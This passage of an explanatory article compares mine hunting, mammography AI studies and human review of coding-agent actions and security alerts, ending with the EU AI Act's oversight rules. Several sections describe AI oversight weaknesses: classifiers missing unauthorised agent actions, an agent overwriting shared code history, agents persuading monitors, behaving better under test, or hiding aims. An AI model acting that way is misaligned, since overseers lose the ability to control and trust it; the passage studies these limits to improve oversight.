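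The 2003 study used 120 mammograms that radiologists had originally cleared, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. With the marks, 19 radiologists found more of the cancers, but all 19 also recalled more healthy women.

Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied CAD in practice, using more than 429,000 mammograms from 43 American centres, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. At those seven, the share of women recalled rose from 10.1% to 13.2%. Biopsies rose by about 20%, a figure also reported in Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes*. The rise in the hit rate was not statistically significant. Radiologists found somewhat more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, but no more invasive ones.

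In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. CAD did not improve any measure of performance. Radiologists who worked both ways had a significantly lower hit rate with CAD.

The d′ values in the table are rough calculations from the published averages.

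| | Hit rate, without and with CAD | False alarm rate, without and with CAD | d′, without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 reader study | 32%, 42% | 17%, 24% | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Fenton and colleagues, centres that adopted CAD | 80.4%, 84.0% | 9.8%, 12.8% | 2.1, 2.1 |
| Lehman and colleagues | 87.3%, 85.3% | 8.6%, 8.4% | 2.5, 2.4 |

In the first two studies, the marks had much the same effect as telling radiologists to recall women on weaker evidence. The radiologists recalled more women with cancer and more without it, but became no better at telling the two groups apart. A reader study that reported only the extra cancers would have made the marks look helpful. Fenton and colleagues also compared all 43 centres and found a smaller area under the ROC curve where radiologists used CAD, so the marks may have made their judgement worse.

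### When the software marks nothing

Alberdi and colleagues followed up a British trial in which 50 film readers, most of them radiologists, had read 180 cases with and without the ImageChecker software. On average, the software's marks made no significant difference. The trial had only about 16 cancers that the software failed to mark, so the researchers assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, put marks only in the wrong place on 11, like the miscues in the airport study, and left nine unmarked.

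Twenty readers from the trial judged the new set of cases with the software's output. After seeing how few cancers these readers found, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the output.

| Share of decisions to recall | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
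| Healthy women with no marks | 6% | 12% |

Readers with CAD recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. They also recalled fewer healthy women without marks, so they required more evidence before recalling anyone the software had not marked. That stricter criterion explains much of the difference in recalled cancers but not all of it, because d′ for the unmarked cases was also lower, at about 0.75 with CAD compared with 1.1 without it.

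Alberdi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something suspicious and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance that it was harmless. ImageChecker's makers designed it only to help readers notice things, not decide what they were. Training that tells readers to search the whole image would help only with the first problem.

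The readers' reliance was reasonable given their experience. In each set of 60 cases in the original trial, only one or two of the unmarked cases were cancers, compared with nine of 27 in the new set. Nobody told the readers that the software would now miss two-thirds of the cancers. Of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the marks more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

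Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. After six experienced readers reviewed the cases, the researchers reclassified six cancers as normal. This narrowed the gap for unmarked cancers, but the gap remained significant, at 33% with CAD and 54% without it.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may also have differed from the start. The group with CAD did nine percentage points worse even on correctly marked cancers, which missing marks cannot explain. That difference was not significant, but if it reflects a real difference between the groups, the missing marks account for about 16 points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers.

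AuntMinnieEurope reports that a further analysis of the original trial's data found both benefits and harms, which varied with the reader's hit rate and the difficulty of the case. The trial may therefore have found no average effect because the benefits and harms offset each other.

### Wrong advice and experience

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether radiologists would accept wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and showed them a suggested grade for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses the experiment.

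| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still chose the wrong grade more than half the time.

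Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of those 12 the radiologists would have graded correctly without one. A wrong grade does not always mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring grades can lead to the same decision. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main set, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The results are good evidence that suggestions can sway experts, but they do not measure how often this happens in a clinic.

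*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included the missing comparison, with nine readers assessing 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI flagged something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 23% of the time, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both conditions. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study cannot rule out a modest effect on experts. The task also differed from breast screening, and a flag on one blood vessel may be easier to check than a grade for a whole breast.

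### One reader or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading.

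The software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports the results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
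|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | one | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, outside the extra-high-risk group | two | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| 10, extra high risk | two | 490 | 136 | 3.6 |

Even if a second reader had found 50% more cancers among the women with scores of 1 to 7, that would have been three more cancers for about 30,000 more readings. The same effort finds far more cancers among women with the highest scores. The researchers divided the mammograms by the likelihood of cancer, whereas the Belgian sonar studies divided images by the difficulty of the seabed.

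Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the software's marks stayed hidden until the end of each reading. Only examinations with scores of 8 to 10, about 23% of the total, had marks. The researchers limited the marks this way to avoid distracting the radiologists and causing more false alarms.

The researchers also wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to be more cautious about recalling women with low scores and less likely to dismiss a suspicious sign in women with high scores, as they should be according to signal detection theory. The high-scoring group also partly avoids the low-prevalence effect, because the radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of its examinations.

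Radiologists were told to recall every woman in the extra-high-risk group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 189 of the 490, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. The radiologists therefore did not accept the flags automatically, but any cancers among the other 301 women would have been found only later.

### More cancers with fewer readings

| | AI group | Ordinary double reading |
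|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. Unlike the older CAD, the new arrangement raised the hit rate without raising the false alarm rate, which corresponds to an increase in d′ from about 2.8 to 3.0. The researchers counted readings but did not time them, so they could not tell whether radiologists spent longer on each one.

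The evidence on interval cancers is less clear. News reports such as Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describe a 12% reduction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not increase them by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% is just within that margin.

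The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11, but radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group. Most of these extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Some may be dangerous cancers found early, while others might never have caused harm. Most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, so Hernström and colleagues think early detection of important cancers is likely. The next screening round should help show whether they are right, because finding cancers early in the AI group should reduce the number found in that group next time.

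This also affects the reported hit rates, which are the cancers found at screening divided by all those found by the end of follow-up, about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have given the groups nearly equal numbers of cancers. If ordinary double reading left about 65 more undiscovered, its true hit rate was closer to 62% than 74%. Even with two years of follow-up, researchers can overestimate the share of targets a search has found.

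### Better software or a better arrangement

Better software could explain part of the increase in d′. Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, and the training material included earlier mammograms on which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer. Developers of mine-hunting software rarely get comparable examples of missed targets.

But the AI group also differed from older CAD in other ways. Readers saw scores, marks appeared later and less often, readers had instructions about the highest scores, and a second reader was used only for likely cancers. MASAI tested all of these changes together. It had no group with one reader and no AI, and none with two readers and AI for every woman, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. It also cannot show whether the same software would have raised false alarms as older CAD did if it had put marks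 on every image.

The radiologists may still have had automation bias even though the number of false alarms did not change. The scores could have caused extra false alarms among high-scoring women and prevented an equal number among low-scoring ones, as the researchers intended. Relying too much on low scores would lead to missed cancers rather than false alarms. Lång told Allegretto that the team is now running the software on the other group's mammograms to compare radiologists' errors at each level of risk. Lång and colleagues also warn that good results could lead to over-reliance in the future.

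Radiologists' trust in the software may already have changed during the trial. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 20% more cancers in the AI group than in the other group. Subtracting those early counts from the final ones leaves, for the last 26,000 or so women, 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the other, a difference of more than 50%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and trusted it more after seeing which recalled women had cancer, but the change could also be chance.

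Other studies have found smaller benefits. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with 1.03 million screenings and found that screening with AI detected about as many cancers as double reading, with about as many recalls. MASAI was also limited to one Swedish region, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. A larger British trial, EDITH, has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women (*NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, The Cancer Letter, 2026).

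Radiologists can also reject correct AI flags. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used records from 50,000 British women to test replacing the second reader with AI. Other readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some correct flags on cancers that doctors did not diagnose until later, either between screenings or at the next round. Overall, the arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers. It might have found some cancers earlier if the arbitrators had known which of the AI's less obvious flags were correct.

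Newer software may not solve that problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a later one on past Norwegian mammograms. The later version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers.

A navy could copy the hidden marks and visible scores, but copying MASAI's division of labour might not save any work. In the invented survey, two operators checking every object would need about 167 hours. If one checked every object and the other checked only the 342 flagged at the middle threshold, they would need 89 hours, 47% less. But a navy whose operators check only those 342 objects needs 5.7 hours. MASAI's arrangement would mean almost 16 times as much work for that navy, though an operator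 would then also check the objects that the software did not flag.

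## Human review of what AI systems produce and flag

Programmers who use AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer, do work much like a sonar operator's. So do analysts who watch computer networks for intruders. Software presents both groups with a long series of items, nearly all harmless, and they have to stop the few that are not. Neither group has anything like a cancer registry, so they rarely find out what they missed.

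### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users by default for approval before running commands or changing files. Users had to decide only on the actions that the program's rules flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

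Even careful users can have a high approval rate. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. To measure how well people review, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

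The published counts imply that they rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%) and that Anthropic's auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers rejected six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have rejected about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier rejected would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped on its own.

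The testers also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Alarm fatigue, the cry-wolf effect and the rarity of dangerous commands could each explain the decline. Anthropic did not publish how many testers reached 50 prompts, and those who did may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default for many of its customers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less at stake than programmers working on their own code. The study reports no false alarm rate for the testers, but if they rejected 3% of ordinary prompts, as real users do, their d′ was about 0.8. The airport screeners who looked for bombs hidden in laptops scored about 1.3.

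The classifier's own results vary greatly from test to test.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | not published |
| Real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, earlier version | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ambiguous system administration tasks, earlier version | 81% | 20% |

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the study behind the last row, by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich. They wrote 128 requests, such as cleaning up old branches of a codebase, that varied in how precisely they defined what the agent could touch. Auto mode stopped 27 of 142 actions that it should have stopped and 22 of 111 that it should have allowed. These rates are about the same, so d′ is roughly zero. This may be partly because auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project folder without consulting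 the classifier. Another AI model labelled the actions, with some human checking, so the labels may contain errors.

### Users who switch the prompts off

Many users choose to see fewer approval prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

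Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. If so, they had replaced a filter with something closer to a cue arrangement, in which they could watch all the work and step in at any point. But users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections, or to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much. Anthropic does not report how many dangerous actions users caught this way.

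OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, also replaced many human approvals with an automated reviewer. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and needs approval to act outside it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that 720 of a typical 10,000 actions inside the company needed approval. The reviewer, a second AI agent, approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted.

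People can still check the finished code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 changes proposed by agents and accepted by project owners in May and June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer on the code-sharing site GitHub. The sample is small, and somebody may have read the code elsewhere. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) had already warned that agents were producing more code than people could review thoroughly.

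### Sorting security alerts

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team of analysts who watch for attacks on their network. Detection programs search records of network activity and raise alerts, and the analysts decide which to investigate. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from just one of a company's detection programs, or about 90 an hour.

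Estimates of how many alerts are false differ widely. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites a figure of over 17,000 alerts a week for a typical large centre, more than 51% of them false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to true attacks. The definitions probably differ, since an alert can correctly report a forbidden program on an employee's laptop when nobody is attacking the network. At the 0.01% rate, a centre with 17,000 alerts a week would receive one or two that relate to an attack.

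Developers now offer AI agents that investigate alerts before a person sees them. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested one on 475 alerts about attacks and 319 false alarms. The agent missed 14 of the attacks and failed to reject 85 of the false alarms, which gives a hit rate of 97.1%, a false alarm rate of 26.6% and a d′ of about 2.5. According to the same paper, human analysts under time pressure typically detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. Those ranges come from general experience, so the comparison is loose.

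*CORTEX* (2025) describes a system that imitates analysts' past decisions so that it can close harmless alerts automatically. If tired analysts closed some true alerts, the system may learn to close them too. If developers measured its misses against those same decisions, they would count these errors as correct.

The table compares the parts of the two tasks with those of mine hunting.

| | Mine hunting | Coding agents | Security alerts |
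|---|---|---|---|
| Rare targets | Mines | Dangerous or unauthorised actions | Attacks |
| Prevalence | Share of objects that are mines | Share of actions that are dangerous | Share of alerts that relate to attacks |
| Threshold | Score needed for a flag | Rules on which actions need approval | Detection rules, and the risk score needed for review |
| Reviewer capacity | Contacts checked per hour | Prompts a programmer can read carefully while working | Alerts judged per shift |
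| Arrangement | Filter or cue | Filter for prompts, cue for users who watch the whole session | Filter |

### Threshold and capacity

Designers should choose a threshold that flags no more items than reviewers can examine properly. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% after 50 prompts. If stricter rules for raising prompts kept every session short enough for the 17% rate to hold, testers would catch more dangerous commands than they did after 50 prompts, as long as the rules still raised a prompt for at least 30% of those commands (0.05 / 0.17 ≈ 0.29). Users would still miss most of the dangerous commands they saw, so fewer prompts alone would not make human approval safe.

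The handling of items that nobody has time to review matters just as much. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a centre whose software detects 98.4% of attacks and whose analysts correctly accept 90% of the true alerts they review. The centre detects 88.5% of attacks when analysts can review every alert, but 97.1% when they can review only 12% of alerts. Less review seems to work better because, in the model, an unreviewed alert still leads to action. If unreviewed alerts expired instead, the centre would detect about 11% of attacks at 12% capacity (0.984 × 0.12 × 0.90).

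Ranking the alerts helps analysts use limited time well. Uetz and colleagues scored alerts by simple signs of risk, such as several different detection rules firing on one computer in quick succession, or a rare type of alert. Across eight data sets, the combined score had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for the severity level that comes with each alert. If those averages applied to the company's 15,060 alerts, about 1,200 false alerts would rank above a typical true one instead of about 4,200. An analyst may need to find only one of the several alerts that an attack sets off, which makes the task easier. However, seven of the eight data sets didn't come from the company, and most of the networks were testbeds, where ordinary activity may be less varied.

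### Limits on false alarms

Developers need a limit on false alarms as well as on misses. The US Navy's early requirements for the Remote Minehunting System set no limit on false contacts. Programmers who tire of needless prompts switch them off, and every dangerous action that follows goes through without review. Security teams similarly write exceptions to their detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions meant to suppress false positives accumulate and persist. An attack that fits an old exception raises no alert.

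A stricter limit on false alarms can lead to more missed threats. Anthropic's auto mode, which checks an AI agent's actions with a two-stage classifier, shows this tradeoff. The first stage, a quick check, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first blocks, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Auto mode returns to manual approval after 20 blocks in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions with the first stage alone, compared with 5,000 with both stages. The 17% figure is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only dangerous actions that somebody had noticed.

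The accuracy of a false alarm rate depends on the judgements it is measured against. Trębacz and colleagues tested their automated reviewer on real actions that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If some users had approved actions without reading them, the reviewer may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9%.

### PPV at real prevalence

Reviewers should know what share of flags is correct under the conditions they work in. In *SIR-Bench*, where 60% of the alerts were about attacks, 84% of the alerts the AI agent kept were true. At one attack per 10,000 alerts, the same error rates would give about one true alert in 2,700. The agent would keep about 4,000 of the 15,060 alerts in the company's week, and at five minutes each, an analyst would need more than 330 hours to review them. The false alarms in *SIR-Bench* may be harder to reject than ordinary ones, in which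 case the agent would do better than this in practice.

Security teams also use the terms loosely, which makes published figures hard to compare. Uetz and colleagues quote one centre that reduced its "false positive rate" from 78% to 48%. The centre probably meant the share of its alerts that were false, which is 100% minus the PPV. A reader who read this as the false alarm rate would think the software flagged nearly half of all harmless activity.

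The drawback is that nobody knows the real prevalence. A centre can count only the attacks it has found, and a developer only the dangerous actions someone reported. As with a minefield, they can at best estimate a range.

### Checking what nobody flagged

Misses stay hidden unless somebody examines a sample of the items the system let through. In OpenAI's example, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the automated reviewer did not check them. If an auditor checked 300 of these at random and found nothing wrong, the share of harmful actions could still be as high as 1%, or about 93 actions. To show that the share was below one in 10,000, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 30,000. Random samples can therefore reveal common faults, such as a type of file change that the rules do not cover, but not very rare ones. Focusing on actions that are hard to undo makes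 better use of the auditor's time.

Planting test items with known answers, as airports do with artificial threats, is more efficient. Anthropic measured the 13.6% catch rate in its experiment by planting commands, and nobody could have calculated it from the approval rate. A company could run the same test on its own programmers by changing only the text on the screen, so that no dangerous command runs.

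The test result depends on which examples the company plants. Auto mode blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands but only 19% of the unauthorised actions in the ambiguous tasks. A company that planted only obvious examples would overestimate how well its software and its staff catch problems. Frequent tests would also make such problems seem more common, and programmers who expected a test might read more carefully than usual.

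### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer cannot rely on that answer. The Swedish breast screening trial partly used this method by delaying the software's marks, but it did not test the delay separately. An analyst who judges every alert this way saves no time, so a centre might do this only for a few random alerts each day and use the disagreements to find errors by both the analyst and the AI.

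It fits coding agents poorly, because the proposed command is itself the AI's verdict. But a programmer can decide earlier what the agent may do. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They evidently read plans more critically, though many rejections may concern the software's design rather than danger. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that each later command will follow it.

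### Trust after an update

Users should have to re-establish their trust in the system after each update, because a better version can still fail where the old one did not. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12 attacks in 100, the new one would miss about eight, including nearly two that the old one had caught.

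Test results can be out of date by the time they are published. Another company, Trajectory Labs, compared Claude Code with Codex for Anthropic, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. When Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had already released a new version of its automated reviewer. As with sonar software, running the old and new versions on the same recordings would show what had changed, but only for the kinds of action recorded.

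### Where the comparison with mine hunting fails

Mines come in a limited number of types, and a two-metre cylinder is the same object wherever it lies, but the danger of a command depends on its context. Sending code to a company's private repository is routine, while sending the same code to a public one can leak secrets. A single hit rate is therefore less informative for an AI reviewer than for sonar software, as auto mode's range of 19% to 89% illustrates.

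A diver can usually settle whether a contact is a mine, but there may be no agreed answer about whether an agent's action was authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as risky but misclassified it as one the user had consented to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrote the shared history of the code. Two careful people might disagree about whether the request covered that. Without an agreed answer, nobody can calculate a hit rate or plant a fair test item.

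Unlike a rock, an AI agent can also argue that its action is safe. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before the classifier reads the record, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When engineers left in the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse on a test set of unauthorised actions. That experiment tested an AI classifier, but people who approve commands normally see the explanations too, and a fluent one may reassure them as a high score on a rock might reassure a sonar operator.

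Finally, a dummy mine in a test behaves on sonar like a real mine in a strait, but an AI agent might notice signs of a test and behave better than it would at work, so the test would underestimate its error rate. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, which can make a harmful request look harmless.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

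Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is one of the two ways trust can fail.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, border control, migration and asylum. A second person helps only if both look carefully. If each caught wrong matches as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, and their errors were independent, both would miss about 75% of the wrong matches.

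These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Most of the standards were still in development that month. The Act does not cover AI that armed forces use solely for military purposes, so it would not apply to a navy's mine-hunting software. Most coding agents probably fall outside the Act's high-risk categories.

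Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's rule on automation bias is weak. It only requires the company that provides the system to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of the bias. But the bias also depends on conditions such as workload and training, which the organisation using the system controls. A separate article requires that organisation to appoint competent overseers but doesn't mention the bias. Enforcement is also difficult, because a regulator can't prove that an overseer relied too much on the AI without knowing the right decision, which is often unknown. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on the bias. Planted cases with known answers could give a regulator some of the missing evidence.

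Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the EU AI Act mentions. Article 14 does not mention alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect, although an analyst who dismisses a correct alert can do as much harm as one who accepts a wrong result. A warning about relying too much on software could even make that analyst dismiss more correct alerts.

Some critics reject the whole approach of relying on human oversight. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. In Green's view, the policies create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt faulty algorithms and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. A democratic body would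 then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, but they think good design can make it effective. They judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. One person may correct individual outputs as they appear, while others look for patterns over weeks and can order changes to the system. The others do not need to catch every error in real time, a task at which most of Anthropic's testers failed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" to describe arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends replacing claims that a human is involved with explicit tests of what the reviewer can do.

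Green and the defenders of oversight disagree about how often human oversight can succeed, but both want evidence that a given arrangement works. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The standards still in development could require providers to measure the share that overseers do catch.
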